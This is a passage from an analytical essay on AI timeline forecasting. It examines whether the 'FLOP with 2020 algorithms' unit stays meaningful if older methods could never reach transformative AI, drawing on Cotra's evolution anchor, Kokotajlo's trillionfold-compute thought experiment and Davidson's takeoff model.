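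Earlier studies had found the opposite trend. Krajewski and colleagues cite one from 2022 that predicted dense models would overtake mixture-of-experts models above about a trillion parameters. They note that it trained every model on the same 130 billion tokens, which leaves very large models badly undertrained. Mixture-of-experts models suffer more from this because they need longer training to do well. When the amount of text grows with the model, the trend reverses. A forecaster could therefore conclude that an older method catches up with scale or falls further behind, depending on whether the amount of data stays fixed.

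Neither study could have detected a plateau in the dense models. Krajewski and colleagues assume that the floor depends only on the text, so they use the same floor for both kinds of model. Tian and colleagues fit a formula with no floor and define the gain by assuming that some dense budget reaches the same loss. Krajewski and colleagues' floor is also suspiciously low, at 0.47. Gundlach and colleagues list estimates from several other studies that range from 1.68 to 2.01. Floors measured on different texts aren't strictly comparable, but Krajewski and colleagues' formula predicts a loss of about 1.5 at 6e24 FLOP, which is already below all of those estimates. If the true floor is higher than 0.47, the predicted gain at 1e25 FLOP is unreliable.

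### Methods close to those of 2020

The LSTM was already out of date in 2020, so its widening gap doesn't directly show how much compute 2020 methods would need. The retro Transformer is a better guide because its design is closer to the original Transformer of 2017, and GPT-3 belongs to the same family. Its exponent is 0.089, compared with 0.093 for the modern version, and Gundlach and colleagues treat the two curves as parallel. Even if the small difference is real, the fits imply that the retro design would need only about three times as much compute to match a modern run of 1e26 FLOP. The fitted exponents are too imprecise for that estimate to be reliable, but there is no sign of a gap like the LSTM's.

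The way developers split compute between model size and data could matter much more. Gundlach and colleagues calculated their factor of 3.7 by assuming that Hoffmann and colleagues' formula for the loss is correct and that developers followed Kaplan and colleagues' rule before Chinchilla. They don't know how many did. By the same calculation, the penalty for using the older rule keeps growing after 2023, reaching a factor of about 130 for a run of 1e26 FLOP and about 11,000 for a run of 1e30.

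The older rule does so badly because it trains very large models on too little text. At 1e30 FLOP, this shortage would account for about 99% of the avoidable loss, and the model would perform only as well as one trained with about 9e25 FLOP using Chinchilla's split. Matching a Chinchilla-style run of 1e26 FLOP would take about 1.3e30 FLOP under the older rule.

On the strict reading of "2020 algorithms", a run about the size of today's largest could therefore count as more than 1e30 FLOP, before allowing for better designs or training text. The loose reading includes the better split, which removes nearly all of that factor of 13,000.

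## Could the methods of 2020 have reached transformative AI at any scale?

Nobody can train a 2020 model with 1e35 FLOP to see what it does, and experiments on small models can't rule out a plateau far beyond their range. Arguments that a finite amount of compute would have been enough therefore have to be indirect. One starts from natural selection, which produced human intelligence without a designer. Another is based on what researchers could have built with a trillion times more compute than they had.

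### Evolution as an existence argument

Natural selection produced humans in a finite time, working on a finite number of animals. If researchers could run an equally good search on computers, they should eventually get something comparable. Cotra bases her evolution anchor on the size of natural selection's search, which she estimates from the computation that nervous systems performed over the course of evolution.

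The first neurons appeared roughly 600 million years ago, which is about 1e16 seconds in round numbers. Most animals since then have been tiny, so Cotra treats the average ancestor as a nematode, a small worm whose nervous system might perform 10,000 FLOP per second. She assumes that about 1e21 of these ancestors were alive at any one time. The total is

1e16 seconds × 1e21 animals × 1e4 FLOP per second = 1e41 FLOP

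To use this number as a training requirement, a forecaster has to assume that the methods of 2020 are about as efficient as natural selection. Cotra thinks they are probably more efficient. AlphaStar's training took about as much computation as evolution performed in a fraction of a second. If machine learning were no more efficient than evolution, AlphaStar should have been about as capable as the earliest animals with neurons, which probably resembled tiny jellyfish. She also sees some easy ways to improve on evolution. Animal populations were as large as their habitats could support, which is probably far larger than an efficient search would need. Survival in the wild depends heavily on chance, whereas researchers could design cleaner tests of the abilities they want. She left the anchor at 1e41 anyway, partly to make up for computation she hadn't counted, such as simulating the DNA of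 animals with very few neurons.

She concludes there is about a 90% chance that this amount or less would have been enough with 2020 architectures and algorithms, given suitable data and environments. She could accept 75%, but doesn't see how anyone would defend 50% or lower.

The other 10% covers the possibility that the requirement is finite but larger than the anchor, and the possibility that no amount of computation would be enough. Cotra doesn't give these separate probabilities. She graphs them together as what she calls a "dummy distribution", which she places at an arbitrary position and doesn't use in her forecast. Her report therefore implies that the chance that no amount would be enough is at most 10%, but doesn't estimate it.

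### Environments and luck

Cotra's total includes only the computation in animals' nervous systems, not the environment they evolved in. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) collects objections to the estimate, several of which concern this omission. Jennifer Lin, for example, argues that rerunning evolution would also require a complex world, simulated bodies to connect the brains to it, and a range of possible brain designs as wide as the one evolution explored. Lin doesn't expect the technology to be an obstacle, but thinks the simulation could take up a significant fraction of the total compute.

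Estimates of the computation needed to simulate the environment span at least 32 orders of magnitude, because nobody knows how much detail a world needs before intelligence can evolve in it. Nuño Sempere's start at 5e27 FLOP, which is negligible next to a total of 1e41 FLOP. Another critic imagines simulating the whole Earth molecule by molecule and arrives at 1e60 FLOP. Ahuja and Schmidt spent about 15 hours looking for the simplest world that would be sufficient, then gave up. They came to think the exercise defeated the purpose of the anchor, since the answer would depend on speculation about what might work rather than on what evolution did.

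Ege Erdil proposed starting from the energy the Earth received from the Sun. Converting it to computation at the theoretical minimum energy per step gives 1e45 FLOP. Ahuja and Schmidt instead used the efficiency of a human brain, which gives 6e40 FLOP, or of a human body, which gives 2e40. Both of their results are close to Cotra's figure, but they don't show how much computation the environment would take. As Ahuja and Schmidt point out, nature doesn't produce an environment by performing operations, so it's unclear how to convert an environment into FLOP.

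A separate problem is that evolution on Earth may have been lucky, since anyone who asks how intelligence evolved must live on a planet where it did, however rarely that happens. If evolution produces human-level intelligence on only one suitable planet in a million, researchers would have to run the simulation about a million times on average, which raises the estimate from 1e41 to 1e47 FLOP. Ahuja and Schmidt list an adjustment of up to six orders of magnitude for this effect and also credit it to Erdil.

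These objections barely affect whether some finite amount of compute would be enough. Both 1e47 and 1e60 are finite, and a large enough simulation should work as long as a computer can simulate the relevant physics. The objections matter much more for using 1e41 as an estimate.

### A trillion times more compute

Kokotajlo fixes the amount of compute and asks what people would build with it. In his scenario, computers become a trillion times faster in 2016, with memory and bandwidth to match, and the deep learning boom continues for five years on this hardware. DeepMind then uses 1e35 FLOP where it actually used 1e23 on AlphaStar. He sketches five projects that would use about this much compute.

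| Project | What the researchers would do |
|---|---|
| OmegaStar | Make AlphaStar ten million times larger, about the size of a human brain, and train it on 30,000 video games as well as text, images and video |
| Amp(GPT-7) | Train a giant Transformer on the world's text, audio and video, then have it divide large tasks into small ones and call copies of itself to do them |
| Crystal Nights | Evolve intelligent creatures in a planet-sized virtual world |
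| Skunkworks | Use far more detailed engineering simulations to invent and test designs automatically |
| Neuromorph | Simulate a scanned human brain, fill in the unknown details at random, and search through variations until one works |

The Transformer in the second project would have 1e17 parameters and train on 1e17 pieces of data, which takes about 6 × 1e17 × 1e17 = 6e34 FLOP. The researchers would then use a similar amount of compute to evolve better ways of organising the copies, by testing 50,000 arrangements in each of 50,000 generations. The project would need more than 300,000 times as much data as GPT-3 used, so it would rely heavily on audio and video.

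Crystal Nights is a version of the evolution anchor with only a millionth of the compute. Kokotajlo suggests making up the difference by starting with large-brained land animals instead of worms, letting creatures have big brains without needing extra food, and rewarding them directly for solving puzzles. He compares this with dog breeding, which changed wolves much faster than natural selection would have.

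Kokotajlo puts the probability that the scenario leads to transformative AI by the end of 2020 at 90%. He would say 99% if he made no allowance for unknown problems and other people's opinions. He measured Cotra's graph with a ruler and estimates that her distribution implies about 50% for the same amount of compute. Carlsmith gives 65% for that amount and 25% for a millionfold increase. Kokotajlo calculates that someone who raised Cotra's 50% to 80% should expect transformative AI about ten years sooner.

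The evidence for these percentages is unclear. One reader objected that the sketches list what would go into each project without showing what would come out. Kokotajlo accepted that he had mostly described how people would train the systems and left readers to draw their own conclusions. He wrote that he could have argued from scaling trends, but the post was already long and he was wary of publishing persuasive designs for AGI.

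The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah made a more specific objection to Neuromorph. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, so at Kokotajlo's figure of 1.2 million FLOP per second per simulated neuron, simulating 100 generations of 100 worm brains for a day each would take about 3e17 FLOP and cost three dollars. If the method would work for a human brain, Shah asked, why hasn't anyone used it to produce a working worm? Kokotajlo replied that worms might be harder to simulate per neuron, since a worm's genes can specify each neuron individually and a human's can't. Shah answered that even a hundredfold difference would only raise the price to 300 dollars. He expected the researchers to find that the plan left many details open, such as how to connect the neurons and feed them information, and to run out of compute while searching the options. Kokotajlo considers Neuromorph the least likely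 of the five to succeed, but still gives it better than even odds.

Shah had more general doubts about the other projects, reasoning that engineers rarely make anything much better than what evolution has made, and that matching a human brain with present technology might take more than a trillionfold increase in compute.

After talking to people who gave lower probabilities, Kokotajlo described how a trillionfold increase might fall short. Scaling laws might stop holding for some unknown reason, as arguably happened with the LSTM. He gave this about a 20% chance of happening within the first millionfold increase. In the experiments on small LSTMs, however, the LSTMs improved more slowly than Transformers but didn't stop improving. This is better evidence that an old method could need a huge amount of compute than that it would fail with any amount.

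### Arguments that scaling would fail

Cotra describes one way even unlimited scaling could fail. A network that could transform the economy might exist, but training might never find it. Training changes a network in small steps, so it can get stuck at a set of parameters that every small change makes worse. If these dead ends vastly outnumber the transformative networks, developers with more compute would only reach more dead ends. Cotra sees no strong reason to expect this, because simple versions of the same training method have already produced many useful skills, including the use of language. She gives an 80% chance that 2020 methods would succeed with no more compute than her long-horizon hypothesis assumes, though she could understand someone who put the chance at one in three.

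In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky (2021) argues that biology can't tell us how much compute AI will need. He points out that the human brain uses about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AGI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts, because brains and computers use energy so differently. He thinks they use computation just as differently, so counting the operations in a brain, or in all the brains in evolutionary history, is equally uninformative.

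His main historical example is Hans Moravec, a roboticist who predicted in 1988 that strong AI would arrive around 2010. Moravec had estimated that the brain performs 1e13 operations per second and that supercomputers would reach this speed by then. They reached it in 2008, but strong AI didn't follow. The example shows that having enough compute to run a brain doesn't guarantee AI if people don't know how to use it. It doesn't test the evolution anchor, because nobody in 2008 could have performed anything close to 1e41 operations.

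Yudkowsky divides the problem into three parts: how much compute is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much compute it takes at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can plot the first on a graph, but he thinks they know almost nothing about the third. A requirement in FLOP with 2020 algorithms is the value of this third quantity at 2020's level of knowledge. He objects that nobody can estimate that value from biology, which doesn't imply that it's infinite. He is confident that people who knew enough could build a human-level mind that used less computation than a brain. According to Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (2022), Yudkowsky expects AI well before Cotra's median of 2052.

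Yudkowsky's objection doesn't apply to a literal simulation of evolution. If a program reproduced the whole process, the differences between brains and computers wouldn't matter. But the forecaster would then have to count the computation needed to simulate the environment and allow for the possibility that intelligence evolved by luck, and the 1e41 estimate does neither. If 1e41 instead represents the computation used in a more ordinary training run, the forecaster needs a reason to believe that training is at least as efficient as evolution. Cotra's comparison with AlphaStar is a reason, but Yudkowsky would reject it as another comparison between things that use computation too differently. The possibility of simulating evolution is therefore good evidence that some finite amount of computation would be enough, but not that the amount is close to 1e41.

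Commenters on the essay discussed whether today's methods might stop benefiting from more compute. One suggested that every algorithm has a range within which more compute helps, followed by steeply diminishing returns. On this view, new algorithms contribute in large part by widening that range, and progress looks smooth because researchers keep switching algorithms before returns fall off. Another commenter saw a problem for Cotra's approach. If the methods of 2020 are close to the end of their range, researchers will replace them with methods whose compute needs may grow very differently. Extrapolating from the networks of 2020 would then fail to predict what the old methods could do or how much compute the new ones would need. A defender replied that the exchange rate between new and old FLOP could still follow a predictable trend over time. But an exchange rate exists only if the old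 method can reach the same performance with some amount of compute, which is the point in dispute.

Davidson's framework is more exposed to this objection than Cotra's report, because he assumes without argument that 2020 algorithms were good enough. Researchers usually measure improvements in software efficiency at levels of performance that the older method has already reached, so the steady gains to date don't show that a 2020 method would ever reach AGI. Lin raises a related possibility about Cotra's report, that transformative AI needs a new paradigm. Ahuja and Schmidt summarise the possible effect as a delay of more than 30 years.

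In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Holden Karnofsky accepts much of the criticism of Cotra's report but defends his use of it. He agrees that some tasks might be impossible to learn even with vast amounts of trial and error, and that suitable training data might be extremely hard to get. He also doubts that developers will create transformative AI in one enormous training run. He says that, unlike climate models, which try to include every major influence on temperature, Cotra's model leaves out factors that are almost certain to matter, so he doesn't treat its median as the most likely date for transformative AI.

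Karnofsky uses the report to decide which dates would surprise him. If Cotra's projections are right, by 2060 developers will be able to afford about the largest training runs anyone could imagine needing. They will also have had 40 years to improve their algorithms and collect data. Karnofsky would therefore be mildly surprised if transformative AI had not arrived by then. He puts the probability that it will have arrived at 50%, and considers anything from 25% to 75% reasonable. By 2100, developers could afford as much computation as evolution performed, and he raises the probability to two thirds.

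This is a sensible way to use an uncertain model, but it doesn't show that the requirement in 2020 FLOP is finite. Karnofsky's argument relies on methods improving for decades as well as on more compute. Even if the methods of 2020 could never have reached transformative AI, he could still be right about 2060, because nobody would be using those methods by then.

### Whether brute force counts as a 2020 method

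Kokotajlo considers it obvious that some amount of compute would be enough. He mentions theorems showing that neural networks can approximate almost any function, and adds that researchers could search for the right architecture. In his view, the real disagreement is whether "a large but not too large amount of compute" would be enough, and he proposes 1e35 FLOP as the limit.

The theorems alone don't prove this, because they show only that a large enough network could behave in the desired way, not that training would find the right parameters. Training might get stuck. The search makes success certain because researchers try every possibility.

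An extreme example shows that this certainty need not depend on anything researchers had learned about neural networks by 2020. Suppose that the shortest program that would count as transformative AI contains as much information as the human genome, which Cotra puts at 750 megabytes, or 6 billion bits. There are 2^6,000,000,000 possible programs of that length, a number with about 1.8 billion digits. Researchers who had a reliable test for transformative AI could run every program for a fixed time and keep the one that passed. The total computation would be finite, as it is for a chess program that searches every line to the end, but it would depend only on the length of the programs and the computation needed to test each one.

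Simulated evolution is vastly cheaper, but it raises the same problem. Cotra defines the requirement as the minimum compute that would be enough, so if the simulation is an allowed method,

requirement = cost of training neural networks or cost of simulating evolution, whichever is smaller

If neural networks could never reach the target, the first compute estimate is infinite and the requirement equals the second. That number is finite, but it no longer measures the compute machine learning would need.

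Programmers were experimenting with simulated evolution decades before 2020, so researchers with enough compute could have used it to search for transformative AI in 1990. Suppose that this search would take 1e41 FLOP in either year, and that neither year's neural networks could reach transformative AI at any scale. The requirement is then 1e41 FLOP with either 1990 or 2020 algorithms, so it doesn't reflect any progress from the 30 years of neural network research in between.

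Now suppose that the neural networks of 2020 could have reached the target with 1e35 FLOP. The requirement then falls by a factor of a million between 1990 and 2020. This factor compares neural networks with simulated evolution, though a forecaster might report it as a millionfold gain in efficiency. It doesn't measure how much neural networks improved, because those of 1990 could never have reached the target.

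Other searches are harder to classify. In the comments on Kokotajlo's post, the AI researcher David Krueger suggested that people with a trillion times more compute should use it to look for better architectures and learning algorithms, not just to train bigger networks. He thought there was only about a 15% chance that existing deep learning techniques were close to the best possible. If such a search found a replacement for the Transformer within two years, it would count as a 2020 method on the loose reading, as long as the total included the compute used in the search. It would not count on the strict reading, because the base year is meant to exclude exactly this kind of improvement.

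Forecasters' probabilities depend on this choice. Kokotajlo's 90% covers success by any of his projects, including a simulation of evolution. Cotra also counts any training run towards a hypothesis if it uses the right amount of compute, whatever the researchers do with it. Her 90% for the evolution anchor's compute or less is therefore not a probability that scaled-up neural networks would work. Her 80% for the long-horizon hypothesis is closer to that, because she bases the hypothesis on networks like those of 2020 and existing training methods.

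### The evidence since 2020

Forecasters can now check some of these arguments against six years of progress. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026) that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had found the proof with the company's AI, Claude.

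Claude was built with methods descended from those of 2020. Its developers, like GPT-3's, first train a large network to predict text, though they now do much more training afterwards. The proof is strong evidence against the view that this line of research could never produce original, expert-level work. Such progress has surprised even people who expected general methods to do well. Yudkowsky had argued against the economist Robin Hanson that AI designs would work across many fields with little tinkering for each. He suggests in his essay that AlphaGo, GPT-2 and GPT-3 still went further than he had expected.

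But the proof doesn't show what the methods of 2020 could have done without later improvements. Since then, developers have changed the split between model size and data, collected better text, and trained models to reason at length. They have also used more compute, but far less than the thought experiments assume. A run of 1e26 FLOP, about the size of today's largest, covers only two and a half of the twelve orders of magnitude in Kokotajlo's scenario. No developer has reported training a model with GPT-3's original recipe even at that scale, so nobody knows whether its scaling law would have held.

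The evidence is more favourable on the loose reading, because some of the later improvements were foreseeable. In 2020, Cotra suggested rewarding a programming model when its code passed automatic tests. Researchers could have tested proofs in the same way using Lean, which already existed. In 2021, Kokotajlo imagined language models that would search the web, click on links, divide problems into parts and check facts. Developers have since built AI agents that do all of this, using far less than 1e35 FLOP. A team from 2020 with a huge amount of compute would probably have tried similar things. But the real field took six years and employed many thousands of people, so a smaller group might not have achieved as much in two to five years.

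Mathematics is also an unusually favourable case. A model can use a proof checker to find out immediately and reliably whether a step is valid, while someone who runs a company or designs a drug may wait years to find out whether a decision was right. Cotra's long-horizon hypothesis is about tasks with this kind of slow feedback. Her target was an economy that grows ten times as fast, and no AI system has come close to that.

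If the methods of 2020 had a ceiling, the basic design of the network seems unlikely to have been the cause. In experiments on small models, the 2017 Transformer improved with compute almost as quickly as a modern one. A shortage of data or a lack of the right kind of training seems more plausible. The loose reading partly removes both of these limits, while the strict reading leaves them in place.

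Even building a transformative system might not show whether the methods of 2020 could have produced one at any scale. Suppose developers built one in 2028 with 1e28 FLOP. They would know that the methods of 2028 were good enough, but they would have no measurement of the 2020 methods at that level of performance. To establish that the 2020 requirement was finite, they would have to show that the improvements since 2020 had only reduced the compute needed for training, and had not made possible something that the older methods could never do.

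## What happens to a forecast if the base-year requirement is infinite?

Nobody can yet rule out that 2020 algorithms would have fallen short however much compute they were given, so a forecaster has to assign that some probability. Forecasters usually set aside some probability for very large requirements and handle it separately.

### The leftover probability

Cotra leaves a 10% probability for requirements above her evolution anchor. That 10% covers both a method that needs 1e50 FLOP and one that fails at every scale. The distinction doesn't affect her dates, because she assumes that in either case nobody will develop transformative AI this century. This limits her probability of transformative AI by any year up to 2100 to at most 90%. She calls the assumption "somewhat conservative", meaning that it errs towards late dates.

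Davidson's Open Philanthropy report uses Cotra's distribution but cuts the chance of needing more compute than evolution from 10% to 4%. He doesn't explain the cut in the footnote that mentions it. Ruling out an infinite requirement could produce the same number. If 6.25 of Cotra's 10 percentage points were the chance that no amount would be enough, removing them would leave 3.75 out of 93.75, which is 4%. Whatever his reason, the 4% can't mean quite what Cotra's 10% meant, because Davidson's framework assumes that some finite amount would have been enough.

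Davidson also excludes simulations that do not reach full automation by 2100, roughly a tenth or more of the total, from his headline result. That result is a median of 2.9 years between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate all of them. It therefore describes how fast the transition would be if it happened this century.

### A 30% chance that no amount is enough

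Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance that no finite amount of compute would be enough with 2020 algorithms. If a finite requirement exists, the forecaster's median estimate is 1e36 FLOP. The uncertainty around that estimate is lognormal, so the exponent follows a bell curve, with a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude.

The overall median is the amount of compute that has a 50% chance of being enough. Since the finite cases have 70% of the probability, this amount must be enough in 0.5 / 0.7, or about 71%, of them. The 71st percentile of a bell curve is about 0.57 standard deviations above the middle, which here is 1.7 orders of magnitude. The overall median is therefore 10^37.7, or about 5e37 FLOP.

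| Chance that no amount is enough | Percentile of the finite cases | Overall median (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50th | 1e36 |
| 4% | 52nd | 1.4e36 |
| 10% | 56th | 2.6e36 |
| 30% | 71st | 5e37 |
| 40% | 83rd | 8e38 |
| 49% | 98th | 1.5e42 |
| 50% or more | None | No finite median |

A small chance that the requirement is infinite has little effect on the median. In this example, Davidson's cut from 10% to 4% would lower the median by less than a factor of two. A 30% chance would raise it by a factor of 50, which is modest when one standard deviation is a factor of 1,000. But the median rises steeply as the chance approaches 50%, so two forecasters with similar views, one putting the chance at 40% and the other at 50%, would report very different medians.

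The average is even less useful, because any chance of an infinite requirement, even one in a million, makes it infinite. The average of the exponents is infinite too.

Including the infinite case hardly changes the low end of the distribution. It lowers the chance that 1e30 FLOP would be enough from 2.3% to 1.6%. The difference therefore matters little to someone who mainly wants to know whether transformative AI could arrive within a few years.

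Davidson's results suggest roughly how much the higher median would delay the forecast date. In his best-guess scenarios, raising the requirement from 1e36 to 1e39 FLOP, with a somewhat wider gap between partial and full automation, delays full automation from 2044 to 2050. That is about two years per order of magnitude, so moving the median from 1e36 to 5e37 would delay the median date by three to four years. This calculation assumes that the target is never reached in the other 30% of cases, but the limits of 2020 methods don't imply that.

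### Why "never with 2020 methods" doesn't mean "never"

A forecast in base-year FLOP predicts that developers will reach the target once

physical compute × efficiency of the methods ≥ requirement with 2020 methods

Here the efficiency has to be measured at the target. Suppose 2032 methods can reach the target with 1e29 physical FLOP, and 2020 methods would have needed 1e36. The efficiency is then 1e36 / 1e29 = 1e7. A developer with 1e29 physical FLOP has 1e29 × 1e7 = 1e36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, which is just enough to reach the target.

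If 2020 methods could never have reached the target, the requirement is infinite, and so is the efficiency. The condition becomes

1e29 × infinity ≥ infinity

This appears true, but it would also appear true for a developer with only 1e20 FLOP, who can't reach the target. The comparison no longer distinguishes enough compute from too little. The question is still easy to answer in physical FLOP, because 1e29 is enough and 1e20 is not. The base-year unit has failed, but the date when developers can afford 1e29 FLOP doesn't change.

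A forecasting model usually makes a different mistake, because it uses a finite number for efficiency. Forecasters estimate that number from performance levels that older methods can reach, then project it forward. If efficiency doubled every year from 2020, it would be 4,096 times its 2020 level in 2032, and 1e29 physical FLOP would count as about 4e32 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. However long the doubling continued, the product would stay finite, so the model would predict that the target is unreachable even after developers had reached it.

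The date depends on when researchers find a method that can reach the target and when developers can afford to use it. If developers can afford 1e29 FLOP in 2030 but nobody finds the method until 2032, the target is out of reach until 2032. Extra compute before then helps only if it contributes to the research.

A forecaster can include this by giving the leftover probability its own range of dates. Suppose that, if the 2020 requirement is finite, there is a 60% chance of transformative AI by 2050. If it's infinite, there is a 40% chance that researchers will have found a suitable new method by then and developers will have been able to afford it. With a 30% chance of an infinite requirement, the total is

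0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 40% = 54%

Treating the infinite cases as "never", as Cotra does up to 2100, would give 42%, while leaving them out would give 60%. The 40% is hard to estimate because no scaling law predicts when somebody will have an idea.

A need for new methods doesn't necessarily mean a long wait, because the limits of one set of methods don't show how long it takes to find a better one. In the interview with Filan, Cotra described a split between people who expected human-level AI any day and people who put it something like 70 years away because they thought deep learning couldn't get there. She thought people knew too little to justify two such separate clusters.

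*Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, a review of Davidson's report, makes the opposite guess about timing. The reviewer wouldn't be shocked if a new prompting strategy or a change in architecture pushed AI "rapidly over the finish line in the next few years". The reviewer gives the example of getting a model to reason step by step, and considers it a qualitative advance that a measure of algorithmic efficiency can't capture. Ho and Berg later estimated a compute-equivalent gain for reasoning models, so that advance had a finite value, at least on the tests they used. Still, a smooth efficiency trend can't show when a method will make something newly possible.

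Weaker AI might also help researchers find the new method. Davidson argues that even if AGI is very hard to train, AI that speeds up research on software and chips might be much easier to train, and could help developers reach AGI. The methods of 2020 might be enough to train that weaker AI, even if they could never produce AGI. His model can represent the speed-up, but not the discovery of a method that does what 2020 methods couldn't do with any amount of compute.

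### How long is a gap of four orders of magnitude?

Davidson's best guess for the gap between partial and full automation is four orders of magnitude of effective compute. In the simplest version of his calculation, the time to cross this gap is its size divided by the growth rate of effective compute. Without help from AI automation, effective compute grows by about half an order of magnitude a year, so crossing the gap takes eight years.

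As with unequal exponents, changing the unit changes both the length of the gap and the speed at which developers cross it. But if the old method has a higher loss floor, the speed measured in old FLOP also keeps rising as developers approach that floor, and a forecaster has to account for that acceleration.

The earlier example with floors of 2.0 and 1.9 shows how large the error can be. Suppose partial automation corresponds to a loss of 2.10, and developers use only the new method and increase their compute by half an order of magnitude a year. At the start of the gap, an increase of half an order of magnitude in new FLOP is equivalent to an increase of one order of magnitude in old FLOP, so effective compute is growing by one order of magnitude a year. The last column of the table shows what a forecaster would predict by assuming this growth rate stays constant.

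| Loss needed for full automation | Gap in new FLOP (OOM) | Actual time | Gap in old FLOP (OOM) | Predicted time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.05 | 1.2 | 2.5 years | 3 | 3 years |
| 2.01 | 2.6 | 5.2 years | 10 | 10 years |
| 2.001 | 3.0 | 5.9 years | 20 | 20 years |
| 2.00 | 3.0 | 6.0 years | Infinite | Never |

The developers reach the last two targets only about a month apart.

A single task can also make the gap infinite. The target is AI that can perform all cognitive tasks, so if 2020 methods could learn everything except one essential skill, the upper end of the gap would be infinite even though the lower end was finite. The reviewer pictures intellectual work as a map on which height represents how hard each task is for AI compared with people. The gap is the height difference between the highest and lowest points, so one very high peak is enough to make it large.

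An infinite requirement would also remove one of Davidson's limits on the gap, because that limit depends on a finite figure for AGI. He doubts that 1e27 effective FLOP would be enough for 20% of tasks. If he is right and AGI takes 1e36, the gap must be smaller than nine orders of magnitude.

Davidson's evidence for the gap's length also comes from different kinds of learner. GPT-3's training run was about 300 times larger than GPT-2's, and he guesses that two more improvements of that size might cross the gap, which gives about five orders of magnitude. Comparisons of brain size and ability in people and animals suggest about two. He weighs these and other figures to reach four. But an extra order of magnitude of brain computation needn't improve ability as much as an extra order of magnitude of training compute with 2020 algorithms. If brains improve more with extra computation than 2020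 networks do, a gap of two orders of magnitude for brains could be much longer for the networks, or infinite.

The reviewer objects to Davidson's multiplication even when every requirement is finite. The review cites a 2021 comparison by Droppo and Elibol in which LSTMs and Transformers have the same loss floor but different exponents. To match a Transformer's loss, an LSTM's compute has to grow as the 1.18th power of the Transformer's, so if the Transformer's compute grows by four orders of magnitude, the LSTM's has to grow by 4.7. A gain measured at 1e24 FLOP would therefore understate the gain at 1e36 FLOP by a factor of about 150. The reviewer adds that three such advances could produce an error of a factor of several million.

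That would be a serious error, but this conclusion assumes that the fitted curves hold over twelve orders of magnitude and that later advances resemble the switch from LSTMs to Transformers. Gundlach and colleagues found no comparable difference between older and newer Transformers.

### Algorithms that need more compute to be useful

Forecasters seldom observe the efficiency of methods directly. In an appendix to their September 2026 paper, Cunningham and colleagues describe the usual way to infer it. The forecaster takes an index of capability that would rise in proportion to training compute if algorithms never improved, then assumes that

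capability = algorithmic efficiency × training compute

Efficiency is capability divided by compute. Economists estimate productivity in a similar way, as the part of output that measured inputs such as labour and capital don't explain.

"FLOP with 2020 algorithms" measures a model by the compute needed to match it using 2020 algorithms. If no amount of compute would be enough, the measure has no finite value, and the forecaster can't calculate algorithmic efficiency either.

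In the appendix's alternative formula, capability equals training compute multiplied by either compute or algorithm quality, whichever is smaller. This changes what a forecaster should expect if AI takes over research on algorithms. Suppose that, in arbitrary units, compute is 10,000 and algorithm quality rises from 1,000 to 1 million. Under the usual model, capability rises a thousandfold, from 1e7 to 1e10. Under the alternative, it rises only tenfold, to 1e8, because compute is now the smaller number. Further improvements in algorithms would then add nothing until developers had more compute.

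Under the alternative formula, the physical compute needed to close a given capability gap also depends on whether compute or algorithms are further ahead. While algorithms are better than the available compute can exploit, capability grows as the square of compute, so developers can gain four orders of magnitude of capability with two orders of magnitude more compute. Once compute is the larger of the two numbers, the same gain takes four orders of magnitude more compute. But neither formula can produce an infinite requirement, because in both of them enough compute reaches any capability even if algorithms never improve.

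Cunningham and colleagues treat the evidence from Gundlach and colleagues as proof that the usual model is wrong. That seems right for the switch from LSTMs to Transformers, but less certain for progress since 2020. Their own main calculation still assumes that an improvement in algorithms helps as much as the same proportional increase in compute. On that assumption, they estimate that AI progress could sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on Epoch AI's capability index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Their rough estimate of the recent effect is 9%. In the extreme case where compute alone limits capability, better algorithms have no effect, so no increase in research productivity would be enough without more compute.

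The appendix also warns that algorithms may not have to work this way. Researchers may have found so many methods that favour large training runs because developers were building ever larger ones. Someone with little compute has no reason to look for an algorithm that needs a huge amount, and no way to test one. If compute stopped growing, researchers might turn to methods that get more out of small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. The past pattern would then be a poor guide to how much algorithms could improve if compute stayed fixed.

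The same reasoning applies to the methods of 2020, which researchers chose partly because they worked at the scales they could afford to test. Nobody in 2020 could check whether a design would keep improving up to 1e36 FLOP. If the published methods have a ceiling, researchers with that much compute might have noticed it and chosen different methods.

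## Can the unit be repaired or replaced?

Most of the problems with "FLOP with 2020 algorithms" come from the gap between 2020 methods and the target. A forecaster who wants to keep the unit can narrow the gap by choosing a later base year, or try to cross it in smaller steps. The alternatives are to measure capability directly, or to predict the target year's methods and count physical FLOP.

### A later base year

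Several forecasts already use 2022 or 2023 in place of 2020, and a forecaster writing now could use 2026. The largest training runs have probably exceeded 1e26 FLOP, so estimating how 2026 methods would perform at 1e30 FLOP requires extrapolating over about four orders of magnitude. The same estimate for the methods behind GPT-3, which was trained with 3e23 FLOP, requires extrapolating over six and a half orders of magnitude.

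If the unit allows the best published methods, moving the base year forward can't raise the requirement, because researchers in 2026 can still use anything from 2020. It can make an infinite requirement finite. In the earlier example with loss floors of 2.0 and 1.9, the old method never reaches a loss of 1.95, but the new one does with about 1e33 FLOP. The new method needs 1e40 FLOP to reach 1.91, and no amount is enough to reach 1.90. A later base year helps if researchers have since fixed whatever limited the older methods. If transformative AI depends on an idea that nobody has had yet, the requirement is infinite in 2026 FLOP too.

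The loose reading also becomes harder to check. A forecaster can compare a guess about what the experts of 2020 would have discovered with what researchers did discover over the next few years, but nobody can do this yet for the experts of 2026. Records of released models don't help much either. Epoch AI points out that they don't show what would have happened if somebody had scaled up GPT-4 tenfold with the techniques of its time.

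Changing the base year frequently also makes forecasts harder to compare. If methods keep improving and the forecaster updates the base year annually, the stated requirement falls each year even when the forecaster's opinion hasn't changed.

### Linking one year's methods to the next

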